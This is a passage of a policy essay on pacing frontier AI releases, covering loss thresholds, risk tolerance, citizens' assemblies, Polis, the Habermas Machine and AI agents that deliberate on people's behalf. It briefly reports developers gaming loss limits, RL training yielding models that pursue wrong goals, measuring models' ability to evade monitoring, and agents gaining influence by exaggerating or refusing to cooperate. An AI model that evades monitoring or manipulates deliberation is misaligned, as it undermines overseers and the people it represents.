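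Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published his company's loss figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The scores below, on Anthropic's scale of overall ability, come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

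| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. That admission makes his warning more credible, though he works for a competitor of the company whose plan he was criticising.

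A common limit would also require companies to measure loss with the same test. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. But these measures will become outdated too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

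Two chief scientists can reasonably argue about perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's proposal, without consulting an assembly. The public has more to contribute to the other half of the proposal, the condition for going past a limit. An assembly could say how sure people should be that they can monitor a model before a company builds a stronger one. Its answer would still be useful if the companies replaced perplexity with a different measure next year.

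### Who sets the tolerance now?

At present AI companies set most of these limits themselves and consult the public very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on whether their frameworks described public consultation, or guidance from regulators, on how much risk to tolerate. Eleven scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and information from industry forums, not for consulting the public.

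The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more in private than it publishes. The criterion also requires regulators' guidance only where it is available, but companies could have consulted the public without waiting for a regulator.

Companies and legislators do say which outcomes they consider catastrophic, but they leave out half of the tolerance.

| Source | Harm it describes | Chance it would tolerate |
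|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Not stated |

No company in the assessment expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Even a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would score only 23% on setting a tolerance, compared with 75% on governance. Companies have an understandable reason to avoid giving a probability, since they could not show that they had met it. But without one, nobody can tell whether a company regards a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe as too high.

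Raman and colleagues argue that industry should not set tolerances alone, because companies, governments and countries differ in how much risk they can bear. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts thought third parties should set the thresholds. Regulators would decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers would have to show that their models stay below that level.

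Their own paper shows how much it matters who takes part. Its first draft, in November 2024, concentrated on the deliberate misuse of dangerous capabilities. They then added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses from automation, partly because of what people said at their workshops. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government. Citizens chosen by lot might have changed the list of harms again.

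### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

If the parts of a threshold go out of date at different speeds, they need different procedures for revision. A rule can expire on a set date unless renewed, stay in force with regular reviews, or come up for review when a particular event occurs.

| Arrangement | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The Commission's power to amend the EU threshold lasts five years, but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects | Opponents of a rule can get rid of it by delaying its renewal |
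| Scheduled review | California's yearly recommendations on the definitions in SB 53 | The world may change between reviews, or the reviewers may change nothing |
| Trigger | Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test its models every three months or when their performance increases sixfold | Somebody has to notice the event and admit that it has happened |

Naver's promise sensibly combines two of these arrangements, though it covers repeat tests, not changes to the thresholds themselves. The time limit catches slow, unnoticed changes, and the performance rule catches sudden ones. Most companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test.

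A risk tolerance probably needs reviewing only every five or ten years, or sooner after a serious accident or a large change in the benefits. HSE's experience suggests that reviewers should also check whether the original reasons still hold. Officials can recalculate each model's share of the tolerance every year. Capability and compute thresholds should expire within a year or two, because engineers can then update them without asking the public to reconsider its values. A trigger could make them expire sooner if two proxies began to give conflicting results, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

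The more often limits are reviewed, the smaller the margin of safety can be. If the number of releases might grow by half before officials next recalculate the shares, they should start with 1 in 300,000 per release instead of 1 in 200,000. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to leave a margin for improvements in a model after its assessment.

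An expiry date also needs a rule for what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. If the limit then lapses, developers have a reason to drag out the talks. Keeping the old limit until a new one is ready removes that incentive, though it could leave an outdated restriction in place for years. For a proxy such as training compute, keeping the old limit seems the safer default, provided developers can ask an independent regulator for an exemption.

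Reviews can also weaken a rule. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the later one no longer committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if necessary, though the company explained why. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of making an important change to their frameworks.

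Publishing reasons helps outsiders notice when a limit has been loosened, but a developer can still change the limit just before releasing a model that would have failed the old test. One remedy would be to let a developer tighten a limit immediately but require independent approval before it loosens one. The approver would need to know whether the developer was updating an old proxy or accepting more risk. Engineers can decide whether to replace a compute threshold with a better measure of the same danger. But raising the accepted yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would change the public's original judgement, and only another public process could justify that.

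## Can a standing citizens' body keep pace with AI?

If the public has to reconsider a risk tolerance every few years, organising each round from scratch delays deliberation by months. The members of the French climate convention first met more than five months after President Macron announced it. A standing citizens' body is a permanent institution with rotating members chosen by lot. When a question arises, it already has staff, a budget, a method of recruitment and rules for the official reply.

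A standing citizens' body is a permanent institution whose members change. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) treats an assembly as permanent once it has a basis in law, parliamentary rules or binding policy. European Alternatives, which wants a permanent assembly for the EU, says such a body would not sit all the time. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* counts 56 structures around the world that regularly use selection by lot. Many are hybrids, or simply towns that convene a new group every year.

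### East Belgium

In February 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, a small region with powers over health and education, created a permanent citizens' dialogue by decree. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, compared eight European mechanisms for citizen participation and found this one the most firmly established in law and politics.

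The dialogue has two bodies. A Citizens' Council of 24 people picks the topics and checks what happens to the results. A Citizens' Assembly of about 30 people, newly recruited for each topic, hears experts and writes the recommendations. Council members are also chosen by lot, all from earlier assemblies. A permanent secretary supports both bodies.

The seventh assembly, on life in old age, shows how the process usually works. In April 2025 the parliament drew about 2,000 names and prepared to write to them, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Bürgerdialog* (2025). A second draw among those who accepted would produce a group balanced by age, place of residence and other criteria. The assembly was to meet on about five Saturdays, two weeks apart, starting in September. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* explains that an assembly decides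 the exact wording of its question, chooses its experts and can ask for extra sessions.

Politicians in parliament must then carry out each recommendation or formally justify refusing it, according to *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, 2024). The committee responsible holds another public meeting on progress within a year of discussing its reply with the assembly.

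Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for citizen participation, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had an effect. One led to scholarships for student nurses, who must repay the money if they work elsewhere. Mehr Demokratie also counts a pay rise of about 12% for care workers as an effect, though the government might have granted it anyway. The region's digital strategy includes several ideas from the assembly on digitalisation, such as information events for parents. By comparison, the jurors of NanoJury UK never got a reply.

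Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have observed the Ostbelgien system since it began, recall in *The Ostbelgien Model* that early assemblies often recommended things that already existed or were too vague to put into law. Following up on the recommendations also overloaded the staff and the Council. The parliament had intended to hold one to three assemblies a year but now plans five in each legislative term, or about one a year.

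### Paris

Paris wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its city council's rules in 2021. The assembly's third group had 100 members, who met for 15 half-days, heard from 44 experts and others, and drafted 20 measures to give residents more say in the city's decisions, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*.

The previous group had worked on homelessness in 2023 and 2024. Claudia Chwalisz describes its method in an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues). The members began with 43 ideas and went through them with politicians and civil servants in three workshops, asking what the city already did, what it could afford to change and how soon. They unanimously approved a final bill of 20 measures. The city council passed it in summer 2024 and promised to review progress after a year.

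In East Belgium, officials study the recommendations after the assembly has finished, whereas in Paris they helped to write them, and the council's vote served as the official reply. Chwalisz concedes the workshops take time but thinks they save the months officials would otherwise need to respond. Officials could, however, talk citizens out of proposals that are merely unwelcome. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes permanent assemblies, and she does not say how many of the missing ideas the group merged and how many it dropped.

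### Brussels

The Brussels region gave its climate assembly a legal basis in March 2024. By October 2025, El Herfi and colleagues thought its future uncertain, because it was largely one minister's project and the region had since held elections. The assembly has survived, and its fourth cycle, on responsible and sustainable digital technology, opened on 10 October 2026 with about 65 residents.

Hannaert (2026) describes the programme in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*. Members will consider the energy and materials that digital equipment uses, dependence on technology companies, the use of data and AI, and access to online services in a region where 40% of people aged 16 to 74 struggle with digital technology. They will meet again in November and December and give their recommendations to the regional government in February 2027.

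A group of experts from research, government, business and civil society supports the members. It suggests speakers and visits, supplies research, checks facts and comments on early proposals. FARI, the university AI institute that published Hannaert's article, belongs to the group and says it does not want to steer the conclusions. Commenting on proposals still gives the experts a good deal of influence, so it helps that they come from different sectors.

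This cycle shows that a standing body set up for one subject can also take up AI as a topic. However, its recommendations will go to a regional government, which can choose the software its own offices buy but has little influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases.

### Panels that recruit afresh

The European Commission runs citizens' panels repeatedly but recruits about 150 new people for each one. Its *Citizens' Engagement Platform* lists eight panels and 1,160 participants so far. The Commission chooses the topics, and the panels have no formal legal basis.

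The most recent panel, on democratic resilience, first met on 18 September 2026 and finished on 22 November. Its members discussed topics including AI, social media and technological sovereignty, and made 23 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel took 65 days, the same as the average gap between releases of OpenAI's flagship models.

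So an experienced organiser can get 150 people from 27 countries through a deliberation within one release cycle, even without permanent members. However, the 65 days do not include the time the Commission needed to choose the topic and recruit the members.

### How long the existing bodies take

| Body and topic | Count starts | Recommendations | Official reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Belgium, housing | Call for topics, spring 2021 | 19 February 2022, 8 to 11 months later | Later |
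| East Belgium, old age | Draw announced, 24 April 2025 | About November 2025, 6 to 7 months later | 4 March 2026, after 314 days |
| Paris, homelessness | 2023–24 cycle | Joint bill, 2024 | Council vote, summer 2024 |
| Brussels, digital technology | First session, 10 October 2026 | Due February 2027, after 114 to 141 days | Not yet due |
| European panel, democratic resilience | First session, 18 September 2026 | 22 November 2026, after 65 days | No legal duty to give one |

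Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* gives the dates for the housing assembly, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss IV* gives the date of the reply on old age.

East Belgium's permanent system is slower than an average one-off assembly, which takes about 130 days including preparation. Its assembly on old age took six or seven months. It had to recruit new members and then waited until after the summer to meet. Nobody was in a hurry, because the region had no deadline for an answer.

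The follow-up is even slower. The sixth assembly, on emotional skills in schools, submitted its recommendations on 19 November 2024. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community ended the process with a plenary vote 496 days later, on 30 March 2026. For the fifth assembly, on integration, about 15 months passed between parliament's opinion and the draft report on what it had done, according to Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*. The rules call for a progress meeting within a year, but a regional election was held in between.

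So far, permanence has made it more certain that assemblies will happen and that somebody will answer them. It has not made them fast.

### What exists for AI, and what is only proposed

The Brussels assembly and the European panel treated AI as one topic among several. A German state held a one-off assembly on AI in public services from April to June 2026. Its proposals included a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. None of these bodies had the job of setting rules for frontier models.

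The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. It calls for both local "community assemblies" and deliberation between people from across the world. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel on AI in 2023. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

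| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| White paper on a citizens' track | Launched by July 2026 |
| Practical recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Published 31 July 2026 |
| Toolkit for community assemblies | In design, with workshops in September 2026 |
| Community assemblies and global deliberation as a regular part of AI governance | Proposed |
| EU law giving force to a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI | Proposed by DemocracyNext, October 2026 |

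Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang have also proposed an assembly on the pace of AI. The older global design that Noema described would take a few years. Judging by the European panels, the international meetings themselves need not take that long. But the European Commission has money, interpreters and the authority to make proposals on the subjects it asks its panels about. A UN dialogue can bring governments together, but it cannot order a company to hold back a model, so a global assembly would also need to know who had agreed to act on its recommendations.

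### Insiders and beginners

Critics worry that people who serve for a long time stop being ordinary members of the public. They get to know the officials, pick up the jargon and adopt the officials' view of what is realistic. A standing body on AI would also give companies a small, known group of people to lobby. But if terms are short, members leave just as they begin to understand the subject.

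East Belgium deals with this by dividing the work. Council members serve for longer but do not write the recommendations. The assembly members who write them leave after a few months, unless they are chosen by lot to join the Council. Ismaël Scheen, who was 17 when he was invited to the assembly on schools, joined the Council this way.

The decree set 18-month terms for Council members, with a third replaced every six months. The Council now replaces eight of its 24 members after each assembly. At about one assembly a year, replacing everyone would take around three years, twice as long as under the decree. If Anthropic kept releasing Opus models at its recent rate, about 15 new ones would come out in that time.

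There is some evidence that experience helps. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2022) noticed in *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* that the Council was learning how to deal with parliament, and that later assemblies framed their recommendations better. There are also signs of the insider problem. Velghe and colleagues warn that formal procedures can make citizens think they must stay within fixed limits.

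A member's knowledge of a particular AI model would be out of date within months, but knowing how developers argue for an exception, or which promises they made last time, would stay useful much longer. That is a reason to have experienced members check whether companies and officials have kept their word, and to leave judgements about acceptable risk to newcomers.

### Who chooses the questions?

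Whoever sets the agenda can keep a citizens' body busy with harmless subjects. Only the regional government can convene the Brussels climate assembly, and only the European Commission can start a European citizens' panel. A government that had promised cheap electricity to data centres could avoid asking the assembly about them. In Vorarlberg, an Austrian region with its own citizens' councils, however, 1,000 voters can force a question onto the agenda.

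East Belgium began with a fairly open procedure. In 2019 the public submitted 23 topics, and the Council put 13 of them out for signatures after checking their relevance and whether the region had the power to act. Only two, care and inclusive schooling, reached the required 100 signatures. Parliament later abolished that threshold, which made it easier for the public to propose topics, but also required the Council to take at least one topic from parliament's own Bureau, where the parties plan parliamentary business. Velghe and colleagues see a benefit in consulting citizens before politicians decide, but think parliament's control over the agenda needs watching.

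One advantage of taking a question from an official is that the official probably has a decision to make. According to Gebauer and colleagues, the third assembly, on housing, was the first to match the political agenda. It led to 20 changes, almost half of the 41 from the first four assemblies. But it produced 45 ideas, so its success rate was 44%, slightly below the 50% for the assembly on care. Matching the agenda may have helped, but these figures don't show that it did.

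Regulators could set part of the agenda for a citizens' body on AI, bringing questions tied to decisions they were about to make, and the body would have the right to choose the rest. It would need a separate right to revisit old answers, because a government or company that liked the last answer would have no reason to ask again.

### Can officials ignore a permanent body?

Politicians can reject a standing citizens' body's recommendations, and a duty to reply only makes rejection more awkward. In 2019, when the East Belgian parliament debated the decree setting up its citizens' body, the party Vivant (2019) supported most of the process but objected that parliament kept the right to reject any recommendation, which Vivant thought showed who meant to keep power.

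Parliament must at least explain itself. Council representatives can also attend committee meetings and ask ministers what became of a proposal, which goes further than the written updates in the original decree. This works partly because the region is so small. Its parliament has 25 members, according to the local public broadcaster, BRF. A national body on AI would have to follow up with several ministries, a regulator and a handful of companies, and the companies could ignore it unless a law required them to respond.

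Published reasons also need an audience, because a minister who rejects ten proposals with careful explanations loses very little if nobody reads the explanations. Gebauer and colleagues wondered whether the dialogue was changing too little to interest the media. Questions about frontier AI would probably attract more reporters than questions about parents' evenings.

A hostile government can also abolish the body. Madrid created one in 2019 and abolished it after a change of government. Oregon has a citizens' review of ballot measures in its statutes but has not held it regularly for years. The Japanese town of Toyoyama invited randomly selected residents to deliberate every year for twelve years before the process stalled. Mehr Demokratie concludes from such cases that good rules are not enough without reliable funding. East Belgium's decree protects its dialogue better than most because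 it requires the parliament to keep holding assemblies.

### One release cycle, or the rules between cycles?

A faster body would need members already in place when the question arrives. The Finnish city of Turku has a panel like this that considers several issues over time. The table gives estimates of how long three designs would take, and how many new Opus models Anthropic would release in that time if it released one every 70 days.

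| Design | Recommendations | Official reply | New Opus models before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assembly for each question, as in East Belgium | 190 to 210 days | 314 days | 4 |
| Panel already in place, with meetings of average length | About 60 days | About 160 to 185 days | 2 |
| Panel already in place, meeting for a day and a half | About 16 days | Depends on an agreement made in advance | 0, if officials reply within seven weeks |

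The second estimate allows two weeks to write the question and find speakers, then the OECD average of 6.6 weeks for the meetings. It assumes officials take as long to reply as East Belgium's parliament took to answer the assembly on old age, about three and a half months. The third allows two weeks' notice and a meeting as short as those in Vorarlberg.

A panel already in place could therefore give its view within one release cycle, but officials would respond within that cycle only if they had promised a response by a fixed date. The Paris method could help if regulators joined the panel's last meetings and drafted the decision with its members.

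Even 60 days would often be too long for a decision about a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after announcing that it was slowing the model. The panel would have to start work before the public knew there was anything to decide. Developers would therefore have to warn it confidentially, and members could not discuss the question with anyone outside the panel.

The shortest design would barely have fitted into the 18 days of export controls on Fable 5. A day and a half is well below Involve's 30-hour minimum, so it would be enough only for applying a rule that a full assembly had already made, such as deciding whether an emergency order had met the agreed conditions for renewal. Using fewer people could save time, but El Herfi and colleagues cite research finding that the public sees large assemblies as more legitimate than small ones.

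A standing body is much better suited to reviewing rules. East Belgium's pace of one assembly a year would be fast enough to check whether anybody had used a revised capability or compute threshold to accept more risk, provided the body had no other subject.

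## Can digital deliberation keep up with model releases?

A panel whose members are already in place would need about 60 days to reach a view, almost as long as the gap between two flagship model releases. Digital deliberation, meaning deliberation or structured opinion-gathering held online, could be much quicker, though software speeds up some steps far more than others. A website can reach thousands of people in a day, and a language model can summarise their responses in seconds.

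| Step | Ordinary assembly | With software | What software can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Three to eight weeks | Days | Reaching people who are seldom online |
| Informing | Part of about four days of meetings, spread over six or seven weeks | Answers to questions at any hour | Reading and thinking |
| Discussing | The rest of those meetings | Minutes or hours, without travel | Listening to other people and reconsidering |
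| Summarising | Minutes for five opinions, much longer for hundreds | Seconds | Checking that the summary is right |
| Replying | Often months | About the same | Making a decision and defending it |

AI mostly saves work for the organisers. In *Habermolt*, Low and colleagues (2026) point out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

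### How Polis groups opinions

Polis is open-source software for collecting opinions online. An organiser posts short statements about a subject, and participants see them one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's.

| | Companies should publish their safety tests | The government should be able to stop a release | Companies should release models as fast as they can |
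|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Chloe | Disagree | Agree | Not shown |
| Dev | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ed | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Fay | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

Polis first fills the gap in Chloe's row with the average of the other votes on that statement. It then treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, and flattens that space into a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. Finally, it groups people who are close together on the map. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would form one group, and Ed and Fay the other.

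The first two statements each have four supporters out of six, but the support is split differently between the groups. Half of the larger group and all of the smaller one want companies to publish their tests, while all of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one would let the government stop a release. Polis looks for statements that are likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus". A simple way to score this is to multiply the groups' approval rates, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for publishing tests and 1 × 0 = 0 for stopping a release.

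The map looks more objective than it is. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that the method Polis uses to flatten the space was not designed for yes-or-no data. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it would divide even a population that largely agreed. Polis also starts each calculation from the previous grouping, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped participants using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but an organiser who announces that "the public falls into three camps" should know that the same votes could easily have produced four.

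Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next. Other things being equal, a statement that all of its first ten voters accepted is 121 times as likely to appear as one that all ten rejected, so unpopular statements are soon shown much less often. A bug disabled this rule from March 2025 to July 2026. The choice matters because people rarely see every statement. In conversations where participants kept adding statements, the typical person voted on 15% of those available.

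### Polis in Taiwan

Polis became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement used it in 2014 and 2015. The consultation project vTaiwan then used it as one part of a larger process on how to regulate Uber. People still cite that process more than any other example.

vTaiwan has since used Polis for AI regulation. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people had voted online by 17 December 2024, and 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei three days later, where the online results guided the discussion. That is very quick. It was also small, and the people at the workshop had invited themselves. Polis reported five opinion groups, which works out at about 21 voters in each.

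Polis collects opinion quickly, but most of the deliberation has to happen elsewhere, as it did in the workshop. Half of the conversations in Gelauff's collection lasted 11 days or less, which fits easily between two model releases. But the median participant's first session lasted just under four minutes and included 28 votes, or roughly one every nine seconds, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned. Some participants may have thought about the subject for years beforehand, but nobody can learn much about frontier AI in four minutes, or hear a reason longer than a sentence or two.

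### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that comes closer to deliberation. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by giving reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, which the team tested on groups of up to five people:

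1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
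5. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. In the experiments, which *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) dates to April and May 2023, human mediators did the same drafting for comparison, taking several minutes per statement while the machine took seconds. About 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, but when time is short, it would have been enough for the machine to do as well as the human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

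Most of the votes in this system are predictions of how people would vote. Tessler and colleagues warn that the second model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. These people would lose influence at step three without knowing it. One remedy would be to show participants the predictions and let them correct any errors.

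For larger groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. If each layer took 15 minutes, a thousand people could have a joint statement within an hour. Nobody has shown that this works with so many people, and a statement that a thousand people can accept may have little substance. One clear advantage of the layers is that people can check a summary of ten opinions, which they can't realistically do with a summary of a thousand.

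Unlike an assembly, the machine doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so organisers would need another system for that. Participants also never speak to each other, which may make them franker but gives them less chance to build the trust that could help a compromise survive later. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises another objection from the political theorist Volpe, who thinks a machine built to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards consensus.

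*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study that found people less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. This would be a bigger problem in a consultation about AI than on most other subjects, because the people who stayed away would be the ones with the most objections, and their absence would bias the result.

### What AI companies asked, and what they changed

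AI companies have used several of these methods to consult the public about their own products.

| Exercise | Answers collected | Who took part | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality | 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed it online in small groups | No documented change |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Wrote and voted on rules in Polis | A test model, then one principle for Claude |
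| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI) | 2023 | Ten research teams and their participants | Tried out methods of consultation | A new team at OpenAI |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI | 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Discussed it online in small groups | No documented change |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked AI answers | Some changes to OpenAI's Model Spec |
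| AI-led interviews (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Talked to an AI interviewer | No documented change |
| Anthropic Public Record | November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Answered a survey | No documented change |

**Anthropic's public constitution.** Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible. That left 275, of which the average participant had voted on no more than an eighth. Polis found two groups among the participants, and the organisers kept the statements that enough people in both groups supported.

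About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two models were equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability.

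Only statements that the groups shared were kept. The groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights or the reverse, so the statements for both positions were dropped. An assembly on risk tolerance would have to face this sort of question, but a filter for consensus would remove it.

This exercise had a small but real effect. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle from it on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole constitution. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, writes in Noema that a small internal team wrote the new version with help from Claude and some outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

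In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Anyone who gauges public opinion quickly should therefore do so more than once. One team's participants seem to have expected this, since on average 85% of them supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly.

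The successor led to changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and gave their reasons, without reading the Spec. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

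OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. Its reviewers reasonably argued against adopting everything, because someone judging a single answer can't see what would happen if a permissive rule let people run political manipulation on a huge scale. But that is a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them.

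Meta ran its first forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Later forums covered questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are doing, and how long companies should keep data. The forums were the only company exercises in which large numbers of people discussed a subject with one another, so they most deserve to be called deliberation. Landemore praises the method but calls the forums on AI one-off pilots and wants Meta to make them permanent.

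Anthropic's interviews show how quickly people's views can now be collected. Anthropic first tested its Claude-based interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within seven days. People described their hopes and fears in their own words, which is a clear improvement on ticking boxes. However, none of them heard another person's view or had to choose between two things they wanted.

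### Agents that deliberate for people

An AI agent could also take a person's place in the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf.

The researchers recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the results of 746 people who passed an attention check. Participants divided a budget among four priorities for one AI safety topic at a time. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a topic drawn at random for each.

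| Process | What the participant did | How the budget came about | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person, by text | The participant and four AI agents, playing other people, debated it while another AI wrote drafts | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview | The participant's agent debated it with other agents while another AI wrote drafts | 6.9 |
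| Single AI | Gave an interview | One AI wrote it alone, using that interview and four simulated ones | 6.1 |

People liked taking part themselves best. Judging by the questionnaires people filled in after each process, the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The remaining gap in fairness was small enough to be chance.

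The 68% figure is the most favourable of three that can be calculated from the study's results. Representatives closed about 58% of the gap in the ratings people gave when they compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% in the ratings people gave during the process. The processes ranked in the same order each time, so the finding that representatives beat a single AI is solid, but how nearly they match taking part is much less certain.

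Even the "direct" discussion included only one human, so the study compared two ways of dealing with AI agents. It can't show what people lose when agents replace a conversation with their neighbours. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

People who send a representative to a debate may not learn from it, but the study suggests this loss may be small. Participants moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of their own budget after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. However, no group answered the questions twice without a discussion or an agent in between, so some of this movement may be ordinary indecision, and the changes don't necessarily mean that participants were better informed.

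### How an agent gains influence

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, to see what brought the final budget closer to a person's wishes. Agents instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative gained influence, as did agents that spoke later or asked for exact figures. Exaggerated figures helped less than honest ones. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

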